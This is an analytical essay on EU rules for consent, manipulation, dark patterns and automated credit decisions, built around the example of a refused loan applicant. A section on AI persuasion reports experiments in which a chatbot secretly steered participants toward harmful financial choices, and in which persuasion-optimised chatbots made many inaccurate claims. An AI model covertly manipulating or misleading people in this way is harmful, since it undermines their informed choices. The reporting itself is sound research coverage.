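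This objection is much stronger for websites and feeds than for loans. A person may visit a thousand sites in a year but apply for credit once or twice, and she has good reason to spend an hour on a refused application. The objection is also stronger against asking people for permission in advance than against letting them correct mistakes afterwards, because a right to correct a credit file takes no time for people whose files are accurate.

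### Who could do the work instead?

One reply is to set safe defaults. If apps left profiling off until users turned it on, users would be protected without reading anything, and those who like personalised advertising could still have it. Experiments suggest that many people keep whatever default they are given, so safe defaults work, but they also give a lot of power to whoever sets them. Defaults do not help with credit decisions, because there is no neutral setting between granting a loan and refusing it.

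Software could also pass on a person's preferences automatically, but earlier attempts did badly. McDonald and Cranor mention P3P, a standard that let browsers check a site's policy against the user's wishes. Popular browsers supported it, but most people had never heard of it. Solove cites Do Not Track, a browser setting that became irrelevant. He argues that refusing everything is easy to automate, but that it is much harder to automate the judgement of someone who would accept some risks for some benefits.

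A second answer is to put duties on firms. Solove would treat most privacy consent as "murky", a weak licence that regulators could declare invalid. Companies would have to obtain consent appropriately, respect people's reasonable expectations, show loyalty to them and avoid unreasonable risks. For example, if someone tapped "accept" on a torch app, the company could use her data to run the app, but selling her location to an insurer would presumably go against her reasonable expectations, even if the small print allowed it.

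Consumer organisations and regulators can also act on people's behalf. They save individuals time and can find patterns that no individual could. Each user sees only her own feed, so someone has to compare thousands of feeds to discover, for example, that a platform hides cheap loans from poorer users.

### Does protection replace control?

A safe default leaves people in control as long as they can change the setting, but duties on firms make people safer whether or not they understand or decide anything. This leads to what Solove calls the consent dilemma. Consent often means little, but a government that decided everything itself would take choices away more directly, even from people who gladly trade their data for discounts. He would therefore keep consent but limit what companies can do with it.

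European policy shows signs of favouring protection. *Embedding artificial intelligence in society* (Borsci, Lehtola and colleagues, 2022) examines the ethics guidelines that an expert group wrote for the Commission in 2019. The guidelines name four principles, including respect for autonomy and prevention of harm, without explicitly ranking them. Yet the paper connects only one of the guidelines' seven practical requirements, human agency and oversight, to autonomy, and argues that harm prevention implicitly takes priority when principles conflict. Counting requirements is a crude measure, since one demanding requirement can matter more than three vague ones, but the result is consistent with the AI Act, which places duties mostly on companies.

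Regulation can protect people without limiting their choices. A diner still controls what she eats when inspectors check the kitchen, and she can choose more freely because she doesn't have to check it herself. The same could be true of feeds and apps if regulators removed the worst practices and let people choose among the rest.

Relying on firms and regulators works less well for the loan applicant. A regulator might correct a bias that affects thousands of borrowers but never notice that her file wrongly includes a stranger's debt. Firms and regulators can take over most of the small decisions that Solove worries about, but the applicant still needs a way to see her record herself and get it corrected.

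The law can also support understanding without relying on consent. Susser (2019), in *Notice After Notice-and-Consent*, argues that even flawed privacy notices can strengthen people's agency, and that the law should keep them but drop the consent procedures. Most people could then ignore a notice without appearing to agree to it, while a journalist or a consumer group could read it on their behalf.

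### The case for deciding less

Some people would rather not decide. Solove quotes two other scholars who describe people as "decision averse", and he accepts that people may be right to avoid decisions they are poorly equipped to make. But he denies that this shows they don't care about privacy, since people often put off thinking about things they care about a great deal.

People can exercise their autonomy by delegating decisions, though they can also lose it that way. Van de Poel and colleagues report the view that a system may acceptably take over control as long as it does not diminish the person's autonomy. They also warn against assuming that autonomy means the same thing in every setting. They cite critics who say that some technologies for disabled people push users to live as much as possible like people without disabilities, even when the users have worked out their own ways of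 doing things. Requiring everyone to manage their own settings could be a milder form of that mistake. The principle should therefore let people hand over decisions, provided they can take them back. This defence of delegation does not cover the refused borrower, because the bank delegated the decision.

Explanation and review also cost money, and the cost of review depends heavily on whether it is automatic or on request. Suppose, for illustration, that a bank refuses 100,000 applications a year and an employee needs half an hour to review each one. Reviewing them all would take 50,000 hours, or about 30 full-time jobs, and other borrowers would probably pay for those jobs through higher interest rates. If only one refused applicant in twenty asked for a review, one or two employees could do the work.

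Speed matters to applicants too. Someone who needs to repair her car by Monday may prefer a refusal in one minute to a thoughtful answer in a week, because she can try another bank the same evening. A fast decision with a slower review available afterwards would suit her better than either alone.

### The dispute over the Digital Omnibus

The EU has been arguing about these burdens since 19 November 2025, when the Commission proposed to simplify its digital rules. One part of the proposal became the AI Act amendment of July 2026. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) had presented that part in June as a way to support companies while keeping the law's main provisions. The other part, usually called the Digital Omnibus, would change the GDPR and the rules on cookies. Both are part of a wider effort to cut administrative burdens by at least 25%, and by 35% for small and medium-sized firms,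 by the end of 2029, according to the European Commission's *Simpler digital rules help EU businesses grow* (2025).

The European Commission's argument about cookies resembles Solove's. In its *Digital Package*, the Commission argues that people often click any button just to reach a website, and that this "is not a real choice". Under its proposal, people could refuse all cookies with one click, websites would respect their answer for at least six months, and users could set their preferences centrally, for instance in a browser. Harmless uses, such as counting visits, would need no banner.

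Markeviciute (2026), in *The EU's plan to tackle 'cookie fatigue'*, reports that about 54% of Europeans press "accept" on cookie banners and 26% press "deny" without much thought. She also cites the Commission's estimates that central consent would save businesses €820 million and the public sector €320 million, plus about €5 billion a year in productivity. She considers the productivity figure inflated because it multiplies the seconds people spend on banners by the number of sites they visit. McDonald and Cranor's estimate has a similar weakness, although they were counting time that hardly anyone spends.

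Industry also objected. Markeviciute reports a warning from the European Tech Alliance that a few intermediaries could end up controlling consent for everyone. She adds that small firms would have to replace personalised advertising with advertising matched to the page, which one consultancy's study found more expensive and less effective. The advertising complaint is mainly about revenue, but the warning about intermediaries should worry privacy advocates too, because a browser company that designs the consent screen can influence millions of people's answers.

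The proposal would also relieve companies of work that helps people understand what happens to their data. Firms would not have to tell people how their data is used if they had reasonable grounds to assume that people already knew. According to Inside Privacy's *European Commission proposes revisions to GDPR and other digital rules*, firms could also refuse a request for access to personal data, or charge for it, if the person "abuses" the right for purposes other than protecting her data. This could affect the loan applicant, because she wants her file in order to get a loan, and a bank might call that a different purpose.

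Europe's data protection authorities accepted the first kind of relief but resisted much of the second. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, gave a joint opinion in February 2026. Their opinion, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), strongly supports action on consent fatigue, including automatic signals of people's choices. But it opposes using a person's purpose to define abuse, urges legislators not to narrow the definition of personal data, on which every GDPR right depends, and asks for the proposed change on automated decisions to be clarified. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Proposal* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that the two bodies regretted the lack of a full impact assessment by the Commission.

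The test for abuse could matter a good deal to workers. Turki (2026), on netzpolitik.org's *Digitaler Omnibus* page, reports on a European Trade Union Institute study that concludes the proposal weakens workers' data rights. Uber drivers have used access requests to defend their rights as employees, and a company could call that purpose abusive.

Other critics objected to the process or the economics. The Brussels Times' *EU wants fewer cookies* (2025) reported that the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory had complained to the European Ombudsman that the Commission developed the package "in secret with business lobbyists". Berjon, in *A Real Digital Omnibus for European Competitiveness and Security*, accepts that a few of the provisions simplify things but thinks that more of them would defeat the Commission's own aims. He argues that people and businesses invest and trade where they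 can understand the rules and rely on the protections, so competitiveness depends on good regulation. This is the market argument for the principle, used here against the claim that protecting people costs too much.

The member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that they kept the existing definition of personal data. They would drop the consent requirement for cookies that a service needs and for those that measure audiences or keep a device secure. Ireland's minister Thomas Byrne, speaking for the Council presidency, said the measures would reduce compliance costs and boost competitiveness.

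In *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler*, the Swedish business confederation Svenskt Näringsliv accused the Council of retreating from simplification. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, criticised the Council for weakening data protection and opening personal data to AI training. *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* (Stan, 2026) had described the same split in July. Criticism from both sides does not prove that the balance is right, particularly when companies can estimate their savings but nobody has counted the people who would lose an explanation.

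The Parliament had not agreed its position by late October, and final negotiations could not start until it did. In its *Ranking*, the privacy group noyb analysed more than 1,000 amendments that members of the Parliament had proposed on the GDPR and cookie rules alone.

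## When does influence on behaviour become manipulation?

In 2019 the Council of Europe's ministers asked governments to debate where acceptable persuasion ends and manipulation begins. EU laws have since drawn that line in different places. The AI Act bans only manipulation that is likely to cause significant harm. Consumer and platform law cover milder forms, but with gaps. In November 2026 the Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act to close some of these gaps.

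### Persuasion, deception, nudging and manipulation

The loan advertisement could involve any of these. If it gives the interest rate and monthly cost, and the woman applies because the terms suit her, the advertiser has persuaded her with reasons she could weigh. But the advertiser has deceived her if the advertisement falsely states that the offer ends tonight.

A nudge can influence people without giving them reasons or lying to them. Thaler and Sunstein's *Nudge* (2008), which popularised the term, defines it as a way of arranging choices that predictably changes behaviour without removing any option or significantly changing economic incentives. For example, the loan slider on a bank's website might start at €8,000. An applicant can drag it down to €2,000 in a second, but many will leave it near where it started.

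Manipulation is harder to define. *Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) describes it as hidden influence, in which a manipulator intentionally and covertly steers someone's decision by exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. The influence can be hidden even when the advertisement is visible. Suppose the platform's software predicts that the woman worries about money late at night, so the platform shows her the advertisement at midnight. She sees the advertisement but doesn't know why it appeared then. On this account, deception is usually manipulative too, since a lie works only while the victim doesn't notice it, and a nudge is manipulative if it depends on a bias the person is unaware of.

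Defining manipulation as hidden, intentional influence leaves out some visible influence that many people would call manipulative, such as an app that asks the same question every day until the user gives in. The definition also requires intention, which software does not have. Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation* (2022), suggests instead that manipulators are careless about whether their influence helps people see the reasons for a choice. That fits a system built to maximise clicks rather well, because its designers don't need to care why people click.

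Yeung (2017), in *'Hypernudge'*, describes how software can personalise nudges. A cafeteria manager who puts fruit at eye level makes one arrangement for everybody, whereas a platform can arrange choices separately for each user, watch what she does and rearrange them seconds later, using other users' reactions to refine its predictions about her. Yeung argues that this makes nudges unusually powerful, and doubts that asking for people's consent is enough to justify them. Personalised nudges are also harder to police than a cafeteria display, which an inspector can visit, because they may appear on only one person's phone.

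### The AI Act's test, element by element

Article 5(1) of the AI Act contains two bans on manipulation, which have applied since February 2025. Point (a) covers manipulative techniques and point (b) covers the exploitation of vulnerabilities. To be illegal, a practice must meet every element of point (a) or every element of point (b). A company that breaks either ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain how the Commission reads the bans, but they are not binding, as Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* notes.

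Point (a) first requires that the system use subliminal techniques, which work below a person's awareness, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" ones. A message that flashes past too quickly for viewers to notice would be subliminal. The loan advertisement is not subliminal, and the Commission's guidelines do not treat personalisation as manipulative in itself. A false deadline would be deceptive. The midnight timing is harder to classify, because it exploits a weak moment in a way the woman cannot detect.

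The EU AI Act's ban on manipulation covers systems that have either the objective or the effect of distorting behaviour. Although the ban's text includes the word "purposefully", the Future of Privacy Forum concludes in *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* that it applies even when nobody intends to manipulate. This matters for advertising, where a system can learn by trial and error that anxious people click more at midnight, without any employee having chosen to target them.

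Point (b) applies to systems that exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability or "a specific social or economic situation", whatever technique they use. One of the Commission's examples, which is close to the loan case, is software that aims advertisements for predatory financial products at people in poor postcodes who are in serious financial difficulty. A woman deep in debt might qualify as vulnerable, but she probably wouldn't if she had only been reading about overdrafts. The list of vulnerabilities does not mention loneliness or exhaustion.

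Under both points, the system must also materially distort a person's behaviour or aim to do so. Under point (a), this distortion must come from appreciably impairing the person's ability to make an informed decision. An advertisement that merely attracts attention does not impair that ability appreciably, but one that shows a fake countdown and hides the interest rate three screens down might.

Point (a) also requires that she take a decision she would not otherwise have taken, which is very hard to prove for one person. Suppose a platform tests two versions of a loan advertisement on random groups of users, and 2% of those who see the plain version apply, compared with 3% of those who see the tailored one. About a third of the applicants who saw the tailored version would not have applied if they had seen the plain one, but nobody can tell which applicants these are. The woman also can't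 run this kind of test herself, although the platform can do so whenever it likes. Point (b) is a little easier to use here because it does not separately require a changed decision.

The last element in both points is significant harm, which can be physical, psychological or financial and need only be reasonably likely. Under the Commission's guidelines, whether harm is significant depends on, among other things, how severe and lasting it is and how vulnerable the people affected are. In the loan example, the bank refused the woman, so she took on no debt and lost only an evening, though her credit file may now show the application. If a lender had given her a loan at 40% interest that she could not repay, the harm could easily be significant. A regulator would therefore have to assess the campaign's likely effect on people like her.

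An ordinary bank's advertisement for an ordinary loan almost certainly passes this test, even if the platform used profiling to choose its audience. The ban would more plausibly apply to a lender whose system finds people in severe debt and sends them false "last chance" offers of ruinous loans.

### What platform and consumer law add

Article 25 of the Digital Services Act forbids online platforms from designing or running their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users, or otherwise materially impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions. The ban applies whether or not significant harm results. It mainly targets "dark patterns", interface designs that steer people into choices they did not intend, such as a cancel button that is hard to find.

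However, it applies to platforms but not to the bank's own website, and it excludes practices that the GDPR or the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive already covers. That directive covers most of what businesses do to sell to consumers, so the exclusion greatly narrows the rule. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) describes this as a gap that EU legislators left deliberately.

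The 2005 directive forbids misleading and aggressive practices and lists practices that are always unfair. Under its general test for other cases, a practice is unfair if it falls short of the care a trader should show and is likely to distort the economic behaviour of the average consumer.

In EU law, the average consumer is reasonably well informed, observant and cautious. In *Compass Banca* (2024), a case about an Italian lender that offered insurance alongside personal loans, the Court of Justice accepted that this consumer can still have cognitive biases that impair their decisions. But it held that offering the two products together was not automatically aggressive or unfair, so an authority has to examine how such an offer works in practice.

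Apple, Google, TikTok and other companies have told the Commission that these laws are enough, the European Policy Centre reports in *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth*. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (2026), Domínguez de Olazábal, a policy adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, accepts that consumer law often prohibits deceptive design, but points out that the practices have spread anyway because regulators have to prove unfairness through complex legal assessments. Kitson's *EU to make addictive app features easier to switch off* (2026) reports that, according to the EU's consumer protection commissioner, Michael McGrath, 97% of popular platforms use dark patterns. A figure that high must include fairly mild examples, but it does not suggest that companies fear the present rules.

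### Enforcement in 2025 and 2026

The first fine under the Digital Services Act was partly for deceptive design. On 5 December 2025, the Commission fined the social network X €120 million, as Pingen (2026) reports in *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*. Of this, €45 million was for X's blue checkmark, according to EU Law Radar's *Commission Decision, X (formerly Twitter)*. Anyone could pay to appear as "verified" without X meaningfully checking who they were. The Commission concluded that this deceived users and exposed them to scams. It gave X 60 working days to say what it would do about the mark.

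The checkmark was a simple case in one respect, because everyone saw the same symbol. Addictive design is harder. Here the Commission has not relied on the ban on manipulative interfaces but on the duty of very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. It has issued three sets of preliminary findings, all in 2026:

- On 6 February it objected to TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommendations. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) describes users going into "autopilot mode", and accuses TikTok of disregarding signs of compulsive use such as how long minors spend on the app at night.
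- On 10 July it made similar findings about Instagram and Facebook, which belong to Meta.
- On 6 November it turned to the "rabbit holes" in TikTok's main feed, where someone who watches a few videos about sadness or body image gets more and more of them.

European officials described the November findings as regulators' first direct challenge to a major social network's engagement-based recommendation system, Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'*. TikTok had already identified part of the problem itself. Its 2025 risk report, which Isola (2026) examines in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, describes software that breaks up runs of similar videos that comply with TikTok's rules and are harmless one at a time. Yet TikTok supported its claim that only a medium risk remained by counting the videos it had removed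 for breaking the rules. Isola argues that this count cannot show whether a user still gets a fifth video on the same theme.

Cases about risk management have a practical advantage, because the Commission has to prove only that the company assessed or reduced the risk badly, not that a feature manipulated a particular person. The legal argument is less secure. *Press-Release Governance*, a July 2026 post on the legal blog Verfassungsblog, called the basis of the Meta findings "contestable" and said the findings were better understood as strategic and symbolic. TikTok has called the February findings "categorically false and entirely meritless", as Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*. Preliminary findings alone do not oblige a company to change anything, but a final decision against TikTok could bring a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide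 turnover.

### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

The Commission published its proposal for a Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026. It would replace the 2005 directive with a regulation and let the Commission itself pursue large cross-border cases, with fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. The Parliament and the Council have yet to take positions. If they adopt the text as it stands, it will apply 12 months after entering into force.

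Article 10 of the proposal would ban all traders, not just platforms, from using deceptive and manipulative interfaces. The ban would therefore cover the bank's website, including its slider. A new list would prohibit ten dark patterns outright, including fake notifications and repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision, and the Commission could add to the list without new legislation.

The proposal also covers addictive design. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026), in *From Buzzword to Legal Category*, note that it and the KIDS Act, another recent proposal, are the first EU legislative texts to use the term in their operative provisions. This may help explain why the legal basis of the Meta findings was open to dispute. The proposal also makes clear that continuing to use a service counts as a commercial decision, so an extra hour of scrolling can matter legally even if the user buys nothing.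 Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, see this clarification as writing existing interpretations into the law.

Companies would mainly have to let users turn off features that encourage compulsive use, such as autoplay, endless scrolling and some interactions with AI. Domínguez de Olazábal reports that the Commission considered turning such features off by default for everyone, but rejected this partly because it might disrupt business models and the consumer experience. In the Commission's consultation, 58% of the respondents who supported EU action on addictive design wanted people to be able to opt in to such features rather than have to turn them off.

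The off switch is hard to reconcile with the Commission's cases. In February it found that TikTok's screen-time tools did not seem effective because users could easily dismiss them. In July, according to Verfassungsblog, it wanted Meta to disable autoplay and infinite scroll by default. If people ignore controls on TikTok, it is not obvious why they would use them elsewhere, though there may be a reason to ask more of the largest platforms than of a small recipe app. Domínguez de Olazábal also worries that companies will defend a manipulative feature as fair because users could have turned it off.

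The proposal would do less for the woman who saw the loan advertisement. Article 12 would ban advertising based on profiling if it targets someone known to be a minor, or if it uses especially sensitive data, such as data about health or religion. The GDPR's list of sensitive data does not include data about being short of money. The Commission's preferred option in its impact assessment would also have banned personalised advertising that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities more generally, but EU Internet Law & Policy Blog found no such ban in Article 12. The campaign group Finance Watch told AFP that the plans on dark patterns "lack ambition" for financial services.

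She might still be able to rely on the general ban on unfair practices, which the proposal keeps. It would let authorities take account of a "specific misfortune or circumstance" grave enough to impair a consumer's judgement. Sibony and colleagues welcome this because it recognises that vulnerability can come from personal circumstances as well as age or disability. Domínguez de Olazábal is less positive, because money worries, exhaustion or loneliness can change how anyone responds to commercial pressure. An overdraft may well not be grave enough to qualify.

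### How strongly does AI influence people?

Several large experiments since 2025 have measured how well chatbots change people's opinions. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi and colleagues, 2025), 900 people in the United States debated a topic online for about ten minutes with either another person or OpenAI's GPT-4. Some opponents received basic facts about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had those facts, the odds that a participant would move towards its view were 81% higher than with a human opponent who lacked them. If 33 in 100 people would have moved towards the human's view, about 47 in 100 would have moved towards GPT-4's. The 81% estimate is uncertain, with a range of 26% to 161%, and without the personal facts GPT-4 was not clearly more persuasive than a human.

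Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran a much bigger study, with almost 77,000 participants in the United Kingdom, 19 language models and 707 political issues. They compared people who had talked to a persuasive chatbot with people whom no chatbot had tried to persuade. The most heavily optimised version moved opinions by about 16 points on a 100-point scale. Personalisation added less than one point. Extra training for persuasion and instructions to pack in information mattered more, but also made the chatbots less accurate. Close to a third of the claims from the most persuasive version were inaccurate. Among some participants contacted again a month later, roughly 40% of the original effect remained.

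The experiments give conflicting results on personalisation, and the British one deserves more weight because it is larger. Its chatbots persuaded people mostly by making many claims, rather than by finding each person's secret weakness. This is closer to ordinary argument, or to deception where the claims were false. In the American debates, participants who faced GPT-4 correctly guessed that it was an AI about three times in four, so its identity was usually not hidden from them.

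Voting intentions seem harder to shift in some elections than in others. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–AI Dialogues*, Lin and colleagues (2025) had chatbots argue for a leading candidate before the 2024 US presidential election. A chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters towards her by about four points on a 100-point scale. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, opposition voters shifted by about ten points.

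None of these experiments measured purchases, but *Human Decision-Making is Susceptible to AI-Driven Manipulation* (Sabour et al., 2025) came closer. Its 233 participants discussed hypothetical decisions with either a neutral chatbot that tried to help them or a manipulative one that secretly aimed to steer them towards a harmful option. In the financial scenarios, such as choosing a product, about 62% of those with the manipulative chatbot shifted towards the harmful option, compared with 36% of those with the neutral one. This is the most direct evidence of hidden influence among these studies, but the sample was small and nobody spent their own money.

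Matz and colleagues (2017), in *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion*, tested Facebook advertisements matched to people's personalities. In one campaign, for a beauty retailer, matching increased purchases by about half. But the campaign reached more than three million people and produced about 390 purchases, so even the matched advertisements led very few of the people who saw them to buy anything. Eckles, Gordon and Johnson (2018) pointed out that Facebook's software chose which users in each audience saw the advertisements, so the groups may have differed in ways other than the matching.

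The chatbot experiments also paid people to take part, whereas a real advertiser has to win their attention first. The experiments covered one or a few conversations, not years with the same feed or assistant. But they used models that companies have since replaced with far more capable ones, so the effects could now be larger.

### Is the ban too narrow?

Critics of the AI Act's harm threshold mostly worry about influence that builds up slowly. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, argues in its report *Governing AI for cognitive integrity* that EU laws suit harms that happen at a definite time, have one cause or cross a visible threshold. Its fictional example is Sophie, a 14-year-old whose feed keeps showing her posts about self-harm while an AI companion agrees with whatever she tells it. Each law covers one part of what happens to her, such as misused data or a harmful post,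 and no authority is responsible for the whole. The AI Act's preamble recognises harms that accumulate over time, but a regulator would still have to trace them to a particular system.

Harm can also be spread over many people. If an AI system tricks 100,000 customers into paying €30 each for something they did not want, they lose €3 million in total, yet hardly any of them suffers significant harm. The advertising experiments suggest that commercial influence often has a small effect on each person but reaches a large audience.

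The usual reply is that a ban without the threshold would cover ordinary advertising. Perfume advertisers associate a scent with romance, and supermarkets put sweets beside the till. Neither gives customers much of a reason to buy, and both work partly because people don't stop to think. If a company risked a fine of 7% of its turnover whenever its software did something similar, it might drop harmless personalisation as well. Regulators would also gain much more freedom to choose whom to punish. The AI Act's preamble already excludes from the ban common and legitimate commercial practices that comply with other laws.

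This is a good reason to keep the threshold in a ban with such large fines, but a poor one for leaving milder manipulation alone. The 2005 directive has never required significant harm, and perfume advertising has continued under it. The directive is hard to enforce, but a list of banned designs and a Commission with power to impose fines could make enforcement easier.

The clearest gap is advertising aimed at people in financial trouble. A rule against it could go into Article 12 of the proposed Digital Fairness Act without affecting advertisements for perfume or sweets. The rule would need a workable test of what the advertiser knew, since the proposal does not oblige companies to collect extra data to identify vulnerable people. That test should not be hard to meet in the loan example, because the platform had already predicted that the woman might need money and had used the prediction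 to choose her.

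## What must people be told to understand a decision about them?

When a bank's software rejects a loan application, the applicant may not know that software made the decision, how it scores people in general, or why she got her score. Even if the bank told her that it uses automated scoring and listed the factors it considers, she would still not know which of them counted against her.

EU law deals with these gaps through separate rules that start at different times. The dates below include the postponement of July 2026.

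| What she may not know | Legal source | What she should get | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| That a system is in use | AI Act, Article 50 | A notice if she deals directly with an AI system, such as a chatbot | Since 2 August 2026 |
| That a system is in use | AI Act, Article 26(11) | A notice that a high-risk system makes or assists the decision | From 2 December 2027 |
| How it works in general | GDPR, Articles 13 and 14 | Information about automated decisions and their logic, without having to ask | Since May 2018 |
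| Why it gave this result | GDPR, Article 15 | Her data and, for an automated decision, an explanation on request | Since May 2018 |
| Why it gave this result | AI Act, Article 86 | An explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | On paper since 2 August 2026, but older systems are probably exempt |

### Notices that a system is in use

Article 50 imposes four duties. Providers must design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, and must mark AI-generated images, sound, video and text so that software can detect them. Deployers must tell people when a system reads their emotions or categorises them by biometric traits. They must also label deepfakes, and AI-written text on matters of public interest unless someone has reviewed the text and taken editorial responsibility for it. The European Commission's non-binding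 *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) connect these duties to informed decisions and personal autonomy.

If a chatbot on the bank's website takes the applicant through the form, she must be told that it is AI by the time the conversation starts, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and careful person. If the bank used software to read her emotions from her face on a video call, it would have to tell her that too. But she never deals directly with the scoring software used to turn her down, so Article 50 probably doesn't require that she be told about it.

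Article 26(11) would close this gap. Under the amended Act, which Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out in full, deployers must inform people when a high-risk system listed in Annex III makes decisions about them or helps to make them. This applies even if an employee makes the final decision. But legislators postponed this duty to December 2027, and a bank that keeps an old scoring system unchanged may escape it for longer.

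### What the GDPR already requires

Until then, the applicant depends mostly on the GDPR and consumer credit law. Under Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR, an organisation that makes automated decisions must say so and give people "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with the likely consequences. Article 13 covers data she supplies, such as her income, and Article 14 covers data from elsewhere, such as a credit agency's file. Organisations usually put this information in a privacy policy, which can describe only how the system treats people in general, and which she would have to read before she knows that anything will go wrong.

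Under the right of access in Article 15, she can ask the bank for a copy of her data, which would reveal the stranger's debt in her file, and for meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision. It normally has a month to reply.

The GDPR guarantees information about the logic behind a decision only if the decision is automated. If a bank employee with real authority weighs a loan applicant's credit score before refusing her, the bank must still give her her data but might not owe her an explanation. Credit agencies cannot always rely on this limit, because the Court of Justice held in its 2023 SCHUFA ruling that a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it.

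Lawyers disagreed for years about whether "meaningful information about the logic involved" meant a general description of the system or the reasons for one person's result, until a dispute over a cheap phone contract settled much of the question.

### A phone contract for €10 a month

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered the case of a woman it called CK. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused to conclude or extend a contract with her that would have cost €10 a month. The operator relied on an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit agency, which found her not creditworthy enough.

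CK went to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to explain the logic of its assessment. The agency had already told her her score and said that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It challenged the order in court, arguing that trade secrecy protected anything more. In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court held that the agency had not told her enough. The decision became final, but the agency still told her nothing more. When CK asked the city of Vienna to enforce the decision, the city refused because it thought the agency had done its duty.

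She then sued in Vienna's Administrative Court, which appointed an expert to work out what information the agency had to give her. The expert's list included the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value CK received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to list other scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check whether the agency's account was true.

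The agency had sent CK a score suggesting that her credit standing was very good, although the operator had refused her because it was poor. The Vienna court saw clear signs that the agency's information was wrong, and it asked the Court of Justice what the GDPR required.

### What counts as meaningful information

The Court of Justice answered this question on 27 February 2025. It first considered the word "meaningful", whose translation differs between the official versions of the GDPR. The Dutch version uses a word for "useful", the Romanian one for "relevant" and the Polish one for "important". The judges decided that these meanings complement each other, so information must be both relevant and intelligible.

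They then held that the GDPR gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how an automated decision works and of its result. The organisation must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data, in a concise and easily accessible form. The person must be able to understand which of their data the organisation used. This applies even if the system is complicated.

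Neither a complex formula alone nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The expert's list, by contrast, had the formula near the top. The Court thought it could be enough to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. Her agency would also have to explain why its actual assessment differed from the score it had sent her.

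The judges ruled this way because the GDPR lets people contest an automated decision and express their point of view, which they cannot do properly without knowing the reasons for it. That reasoning could matter for the proposed GDPR changes, under which companies could refuse access requests made for purposes other than data protection. CK presumably cared more about her phone than about data protection, but the Court said the information was meant to help people contest the decision.

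The ruling makes explanations easier to use and harder to verify. A sentence about what would have changed her result would help CK more than a page of algebra. But the expert wanted the formula and the other scores so that CK could tell if the agency's account was wrong, and a short explanation in plain language does not let her do that.

### Who decides what is a trade secret?

Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if it would compromise a company's business secrets. The Court of Justice ruled that this rule was incompatible with the GDPR, because a country cannot decide in advance a question that depends on the facts of each case. It also held that protecting secrets does not justify withholding all information.

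The judges also did not order companies to publish their formulas. A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court. The authority or court then weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see.

This is a sensible compromise, since a company can no longer end the discussion by claiming a trade secret, and its competitors learn nothing. It also lets somebody compare the formula with the explanation. But it is slow, as more than five years passed between the Austrian decision in CK's favour and the ruling from Luxembourg, and the case then had to go back to Vienna. Few people would keep going that long over €10 a month, and an authority with thousands of complaints may not have the staff to examine scoring models.

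### The AI Act's right to an explanation

Article 86 of the AI Act covers some decisions that the GDPR's right does not cover. An affected person can ask a deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the role a high-risk system played and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and she must believe it harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights. Her belief is enough to meet that last condition, at least on the wording.

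The Parliament added this right late in the negotiations. *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO* (Wendehorst and Dorffner, 2025), a legal opinion for Austria's social affairs ministry, calls it the Act's only true right for affected persons. Wendehorst had proposed rights of this kind in an earlier report, so she is not a neutral observer. Wendehorst and Dorffner read the article as covering, in principle, any use of a system that could substantially influence a decision, so it would apply where a bank employee looks at the score and then signs the refusal. The Act's preamble is a little narrower and refers to decisions based mainly on the system's output.

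Wendehorst and Dorffner also acknowledge that the SCHUFA ruling removed much of the need for a separate right, because it extended the GDPR to many scores that humans pass on. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. An applicant refused by a fully automated system would therefore use the GDPR.

Article 86's start date is unclear. The *Article 86* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed only the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III, so it did not directly change the date for Article 86, which is in Chapter IX. But those sections include the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, and Article 86 depends on that classification.

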